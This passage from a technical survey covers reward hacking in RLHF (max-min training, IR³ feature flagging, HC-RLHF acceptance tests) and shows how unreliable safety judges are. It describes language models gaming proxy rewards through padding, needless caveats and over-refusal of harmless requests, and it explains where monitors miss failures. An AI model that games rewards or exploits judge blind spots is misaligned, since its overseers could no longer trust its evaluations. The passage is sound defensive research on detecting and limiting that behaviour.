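The formula follows from splitting the true reward into two parts. The first is r times the proxy, which contributes r·a. The second is uncorrelated with the proxy, and its worst possible contribution is the formula's second term. A weaker correlation therefore makes the method give less weight to proxy reward and penalise drift more.

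In the confident-invention example, r is 0.81. For β = 1, the bound guarantees an improvement of 0.18 points over the reference model, which matches the actual improvement from 0.29 to 0.47. For β = 0.25, it allows a decline of 0.58, which also matches the actual change. The bound is usually less precise, but it is exact here because, with only three answers, the true reward happens to be the worst one consistent with the correlation.

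| Method | Correct | Invented | Mean proxy reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty with the best β | 61% | 10% | 1.81 | 0.51 |
| ORPO | 91% | 9% | 2.09 | 0.83 |
| Max-min | 94% | 6% | 2.06 | 0.88 |

The max-min policy still invents 6% of its answers because the correlation doesn't rule out that the invented answer is excellent. ORPO and max-min guarantee an improvement over the reference model for exactly the same policies, those with a > √((1 − r²)χ²), but differ in which of these policies they select.

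Liu, Sun and Zheng tested max-min training in five environments designed to show reward hacking. Its worst-case reward was better than ORPO's in all of them. Over a wide range of correlations, its average reward was also higher and varied less. A second version, which assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, also shows which features would do the most damage if the proxy weighted them wrongly.

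The guarantee depends on r, which the team has to choose. They could estimate it by having people rate a sample of the reference model's answers, which is easier than rating new answers throughout training. But the sample may miss rare failures, so it is safer to set r deliberately low. In the example, a sample of 100 answers has a 37% chance of containing no inventions. If it contains none, the proxy and true rewards appear perfectly correlated, so r would be set to 1 and the penalty would disappear.

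The divergence is also hard to estimate for language models. A long answer can have an extremely small probability under the reference model, and a few such answers can dominate χ². Liu, Sun and Zheng find that robustness requires accurate estimates of how often each policy visits each state and action.

### Capping the hacked part of the reward

IR³ (interpretable reward reconstruction and rectification) tries to identify the reward hack and limit it directly. It starts after ordinary RLHF and needs only the model's answers from before and after that training.

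First, Beigi and colleagues reconstruct the reward that would explain the change in behaviour. For each prompt, a network receives one answer from the trained model and four from the original, and learns to score the trained model's answer highest. This relies on the same link between rewards and probabilities as DPO. In tests with five known reward models, the reconstructed scores had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the scores from those models.

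Next, a sparse autoencoder splits the network's internal activations into many features, only a few of which are active for any answer. Because the reward is a linear function of the activations, each feature contributes to it separately. Researchers can see what a feature represents by inspecting the answers that activate it most strongly.

The method then compares each feature's average contribution on known examples of hacking with its usual contribution. It flags any feature that raises the reward on those examples and whose average there is more than two standard deviations above normal. Suppose a feature for needless caveats usually contributes 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.4, but averages 1.4 on the hacking examples. The method flags it because 1.4 is 2.75 standard deviations above normal. A helpfulness feature that rises from 1.8 to 2.0, with a standard deviation of 0.5, stays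 in the clean part of the reward.

With the reward split in this way, the constrained version solves

maximise E[R_clean], subject to E[R_hack] ≤ ε,

with a KL term to keep the corrected model close to the one being repaired. The limit ε is typically 10% to 20% of the original model's hacked reward, and a learned multiplier enforces it. Beigi and colleagues also tried dropping the hacked part, subtracting it with a fixed weight, and fine-tuning the model on its own least-hacked answers.

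| Training | Gold score | Proxy score minus gold score | Refuses harmless requests | Refuses harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on the proxy | 3.52 | 1.86 | 23.4% | 89.8% |
| With KL regularisation | 3.78 | 1.42 | 18.2% | 88.2% |
| IR³, hacked part dropped | 4.21 | 0.62 | 10.8% | 90.8% |
| IR³, fixed penalty | 4.38 | 0.41 | 8.2% | 91.2% |
| IR³, constraint | 4.35 | 0.45 | 8.8% | 90.9% |
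| IR³, fine-tuning on selected answers | 4.12 | 0.71 | 11.5% | 90.2% |

All four versions reduced hacking much more than KL regularisation did. The constraint did no better than the fixed penalty, so most of the benefit seems to come from identifying the right features. The constraint's remaining advantage is that a team can choose a limit instead of tuning a weight. That limit applies to the estimated hacked reward, which could be low even if the model is exploiting something the method failed to flag.

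In three tests, the estimate ranked a hacked answer above a normal one 86% to 91% of the time, compared with 68% to 72% for the proxy reward alone. The flagged features represented repetition, padding and unnecessary caveats when the hacking produced excessive length, and stock refusals, hedging and appeals to safety when it produced excessive caution.

A team therefore needs labelled examples of each kind of hacking it wants to remove. Beigi and colleagues estimate that 100 to 500 are enough, but someone must already know what the hack looks like. The model may find a new shortcut after the repair, and the team would need to notice it and label more examples before the method could limit it.

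## Testing whether the finished model meets its constraints

A new shortcut may not show up in the scores that guide training, because those scores can contain the very error that the model exploits. A team therefore has to test the finished model on new prompts with a different judge. (A judge is whoever or whatever decides if an answer is harmful: a person, a list of keywords, a trained classifier or another language model.)

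### An acceptance procedure

The order of the steps matters, because a team that sees its results first can always find a threshold that its model meets.

1. Before training, write down the threshold, the test prompts, the judge and the confidence level. Keep the test prompts out of training, tuning and the choice between checkpoints.
2. After training, generate answers with the settings that users will get, and score them with a judge other than the cost model used in training. Have people label a random sample, including answers that the judge passed.
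3. Report the mean, the tail (such as the conditional value at risk) and each category of harm. Report adversarial prompts separately from ordinary ones.
4. Measure how often the model refuses harmless requests, and test its general ability separately.
5. Accept the model only if the upper confidence limit on its failure rate is below the threshold. An estimate below the threshold isn't enough.
6. To claim that the constraint improved the model, compare it with a well-tuned fixed penalty at equal helpfulness or equal KL divergence.

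A team can break down its results by category using the 19 harm categories and three severity levels of PKU-SafeRLHF. Some categories overlap, so one kind of failure can appear in two rows of the report. For example, Ji and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between economic crime and white-collar crime.

### How much a clean test proves

If a model fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, this is about 5%. A test with no failures in 3,000 trials therefore supports a failure rate below about 0.1% at 95% confidence. The 95% upper limit after n trials with no failures is about 3/n. The table gives the upper limit for other results.

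| Independent trials | No failures | 1 failure | 5 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 10.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 3.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.47% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% | 0.35% |

A small test also rejects many models that meet the constraint. Suppose the threshold is a 1% failure rate and the model's true rate is 0.5%. With 300 trials, the model passes only if it never fails, which happens 22% of the time. With 3,000 trials, it can fail up to 20 times and still pass, and it passes 92% of the time.

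The trials have to be independent. Ten answers to the same prompt are not, because a prompt that gets one harmful answer will probably get more. In the worst case, each prompt's ten answers are all harmful or all harmless, and 3,000 harmless answers to 300 prompts support only the 1% limit for 300 trials.

Dividing the test into categories also weakens it. If 3,000 prompts cover 19 categories evenly, each category has about 158, and a category with no failures supports a failure rate below 1.9% at 95% confidence. For 95% confidence in all 19 limits at once, each limit rises to 3.7%.

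These limits apply only to prompts like those tested. A clean result on plainly worded English requests doesn't set an upper limit on the failure rate for role-play, other languages or prompts from an attacker who keeps searching until something works.

### High-confidence safe RLHF

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, introduce HC-RLHF, a version of Safe RLHF that returns a trained model only if it passes a statistical test. HC-RLHF follows the Seldonian framework, in which the user chooses a limit and a probability δ, and the probability that the algorithm returns a model that breaks the limit must be at most δ. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) describes earlier algorithms of this kind, including some for digital marketing that guarantee a minimum expected return.

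HC-RLHF first splits the prompts into a large part for training and a smaller part for the final test. Training then uses a pessimistic version of the constraint,

m + K·s ≤ b, with K = 4t/√B + 2t′/√n.

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the sampled costs, b is the threshold, B is the batch size and n is the number of test prompts. The factors t and t′ come from Student's t-distribution and are about 1.3 when δ = 0.1. The extra margin is there because training checks the constraint many times on the same prompts, so it tends to find a model that looks safer on them than it really is.

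For the final test, the finished model answers the reserved prompts. HC-RLHF returns the model if m + t′s/√n is at most b. Otherwise, it returns "No Solution Found", and the team can go back to the original model.

In the earlier three-answer example, with a limit of 10% harmful answers and δ = 0.1, a model passes the final test with at most 6 harmful answers out of 100, or 376 out of 4,000. The training constraint is much stricter. With batches of 64 and 4,000 test prompts, it allows at most about 1.5% harmful answers. Nearly all of that margin comes from the batch term, so a team with small batches may give up a lot of helpfulness to pass a test its model would have passed anyway.

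Chittepu and colleagues prove that HC-RLHF has at most a δ probability of returning a model whose mean cost exceeds b. The proof assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed, which is reasonable for a large test, and that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts.

The guarantee covers the cost model's score, not harm itself. If the cost model scores a harmful answer as safe, the final test also treats it as safe. The score is harder to interpret in HC-RLHF than in Safe RLHF, because Chittepu and colleagues train the cost model only on comparisons and leave out the terms that set zero as the border between safe and harmful answers. A mean cost below zero therefore has no fixed meaning in terms of harm.

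The guarantee also covers only one attempt. When δ = 0.1, a model just over the limit has nearly a 10% chance of passing. If a team trains ten such models and tests each on fresh prompts, at least one will pass about 65% of the time. A team that plans several attempts should divide δ among them.

The experiments used models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. In the main test of the guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues ran HC-RLHF 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B with b = 0 and δ = 0.1, and found no violations on a large held-out set. Zero failures in 30 runs supports a failure rate below 9.5%, just under the promised 10%. But all 30 models passed the final test, so the experiment did not show that the test can reject a bad model.

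They also trained Llama-3.2-3B once at each of five thresholds for mean cost (0, −4, −7, −9 and −12). HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed −9 and −12. However, HC-RLHF was trained to a limit below each threshold, and Safe RLHF might have done as well with the same margin.

GPT-4 compared responses from the HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF versions of Llama on 100 new prompts. It rated HC-RLHF more helpful on 55 prompts and Safe RLHF on 30, with the rest tied. It rated HC-RLHF more harmless on 46 and Safe RLHF on 29, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 6% of the time. The gain in helpfulness is hard to attribute to the constraint, since a stricter limit cannot raise the best achievable objective. It may reflect some other difference between the training runs.

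The guarantee comes from the final test, which works however the model was trained. A team that uses MoCAN or a fixed penalty can hold out some prompts and run the same test, preferably with a better judge than the cost model.

### How far judges disagree

Errors in the judge can be much larger than sampling error. Ji and colleagues compared five moderation tools on the same labelled data. The first two columns of figures are their results, and the last is the share of answers each tool would flag if 5% of a model's answers were really harmful.

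| Tool | Harmful answers flagged | Harmless answers flagged | Share flagged at 5% harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 59% | 5.5% | 8.2% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87% | 10.7% | 14.5% |
| Perspective API | 11% | 5.3% | 5.6% |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 5% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF moderation model | 94% | 7.7% | 12.0% |

The same model would pass a 1% limit with one tool and fail a 10% limit with another. Perspective's figure is close to the true one only because its false positives and false negatives nearly cancel. The last tool had an advantage because Ji and colleagues trained it on their own dataset. Since errors can cancel, a team should report a judge's false positive and false negative rates separately, as *Know Thy Judge* (2025) does, along with its accuracy.

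Verdicts differ just as much between cost models. The *Certifiable Safe RLHF* paper scored 1,000 answers from a Safe RLHF model with two cost models. Safe RLHF's cost model classified 94 as safe, and the paper's new one 786. People agreed with about 91% of each model's "safe" verdicts, so the main difference is that Safe RLHF's cost model flagged at least 628 safe answers as unsafe. The test prompts came from the team that built the new cost model, which may have helped it. Ji and colleagues, by contrast, found that a score of zero on their cost model matched the boundary that human raters drew between safe and unsafe answers. The prompts and cost models differed, so the two results don't necessarily conflict, but together they suggest that a team should check the zero threshold on its own prompts.

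Keyword matching detects only whether an answer contains a stock refusal. As a measure of safety, it can misclassify harmless answers that don't refuse and harmful answers that open with an apology. Hounie and colleagues scored safety with both keywords and a learned cost model, but on different sets of prompts, so their results don't show how often the two measures disagree about the same answer.

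Language-model judges are more flexible, but the choice of judge can decide the result. *MUSE* (2026), which presents a platform for safety testing, had GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 judge the same 190 conversation turns using identical instructions. The two agreed on 84% of the turns. GPT-4o classified 12.1% of the turns as complying with the harmful request, compared with 4.7% for GPT-5.2, so the tested models would have exceeded a 10% limit only with GPT-4o as the judge.

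A judge's instructions also affect its verdicts. In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) ran seven judges on about 563,000 answers from 16 models. Agreement among the seven was 0.23 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is full agreement. Two of the judges used the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with different instructions, and their agreement was only 0.03. Kappa can be low when one judge flags far more answers than another, even if they rank answers similarly. Agreement among all seven fell to 0.10 on attacks that split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts.

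Jeon and colleagues then kept only the answers that either no judge or at least five judges called harmful. Agreement rose to 0.81, but the filtering removed 45% of the data. A high agreement figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many difficult cases the researchers left out.

Agreement among judges doesn't show that they are right. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four published judges with 6,642 human labels on answers from four open models under attack. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges did little better than guessing. For some requests, the judges were nearly unanimous but consistently disagreed with the human labels, so taking a vote among them wouldn't have helped.

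These cases were unusually hard because another judge had already flagged every answer in the sample. The judges' accuracy over all of a model's answers would be higher. But when real failures are rare, flagged answers largely determine the measured failure rate, and the judges were least accurate on those answers.

The same paper shows how selection makes judge errors worse. The Best-of-N attack tries up to 10,000 variations of a prompt and keeps an answer that the judge flags, which favours harmless answers that the judge wrongly flags as harmful. In one comparison it appeared to be the most successful attack, but it was the least successful after correcting for these false alarms. A team that trains many checkpoints and keeps the one with the lowest measured harm has the opposite problem, because this selection favours models whose harmful answers the judge misses.

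Changing the judge can also change which method looks best. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) compared two common judges across 10 attacks and 25 models. The gap between the judges' results varied enough by model and attack to alter rankings.

People can put a bound on these errors by labeling only some of the answers. Suppose a judge flags 60 of 3,000 answers, and people confirm that 20 of those are harmful. They also read 600 random answers from the other 2,940 and find no harm. At 95% confidence, fewer than 0.5% of the unflagged answers are harmful, so at most about 1.2% of all 3,000 answers are. Without the random sample, the team would report 0.7% and not know how many harmful answers the judge had missed.

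The labels must describe the answers, not the prompts. In their final test, Jeon and colleagues took the labels from the original prompts, so a refusal of a harmful request still counted as harmful. Such labels can be used to test whether a classifier recognises dangerous requests, but not whether a model answered them safely.

### Refusals of harmless requests

A model that refuses everything passes any test of harm, so the team also needs prompts that sound dangerous but aren't. XSTest contains 450 prompts, some harmless but containing alarming keywords, and others harmful. OR-Bench has a "Hard" set for detecting over-refusal and a "Toxic" set of harmful prompts. Harmless and harmful prompts need separate scores, because in a combined score a gain on one can hide a loss on the other.

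The choice of judge also affects the result. The *Certifiable Safe RLHF* paper measured how often the Safe RLHF model responded appropriately on XSTest, by answering harmless prompts and refusing harmful ones. The rate was 89% when people judged the responses, 91% when the paper's new cost model did, and 7% when Safe RLHF's cost model did. A team that relied on Safe RLHF's cost model would wrongly conclude that the model had failed on almost every prompt.

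General ability needs its own tests, such as maths, factual knowledge and ordinary instructions, that compare the model before and after fine-tuning. Refusal tests can't detect that a model has become worse at maths if it still answers every harmless question.

### A fair comparison with a fixed penalty

A constrained model may be safer than a penalised one only because it is less helpful. To check, the team can train models with several penalty weights and plot harm against helpfulness. Suppose one weight gives a 50% win rate with 8% harm, and another gives 44% with 4%. A constrained model with a 47% win rate and 6% harm lies on the line between them, so the constraint has saved some tuning but hasn't improved the trade-off. A constrained model with the same win rate and 3% harm would be an improvement. The same comparison works with KL divergence in place of helpfulness.

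For an average constraint, constrained training is expected to tie with a fixed-weight penalty, because the right fixed weight leads to the same ideal policy. Pointwise constraints could do better, since no single weight can reproduce a separate multiplier for each example. Both methods should get the same tuning budget, and the report should include the number of runs each one used.

Hounie and colleagues come closest to such a test. Their pointwise model stayed closer to the reference model than the fixed-penalty model did, and it gave more harmless answers (96%, compared with 71% at a penalty weight of 5). Improving on both measures is stronger evidence than improving on one, though a fixed penalty with a different weight might have come closer to matching the pointwise model.

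Results also varied a lot between runs at one setting of the average constraint, where the share of harmless answers was 78% ± 30, compared with 96% ± 2 for pointwise constraints. With a spread that large, one good run is weak evidence for a method, and a team that retrains a model has to repeat the acceptance test.

The PD-DPO paper compared more methods, though not all the main ones. In both studies, the developers of one of the methods ran the comparison. None of the works discussed here independently reruns the main constrained methods with the same starting model, data, tuning budget and human judges.
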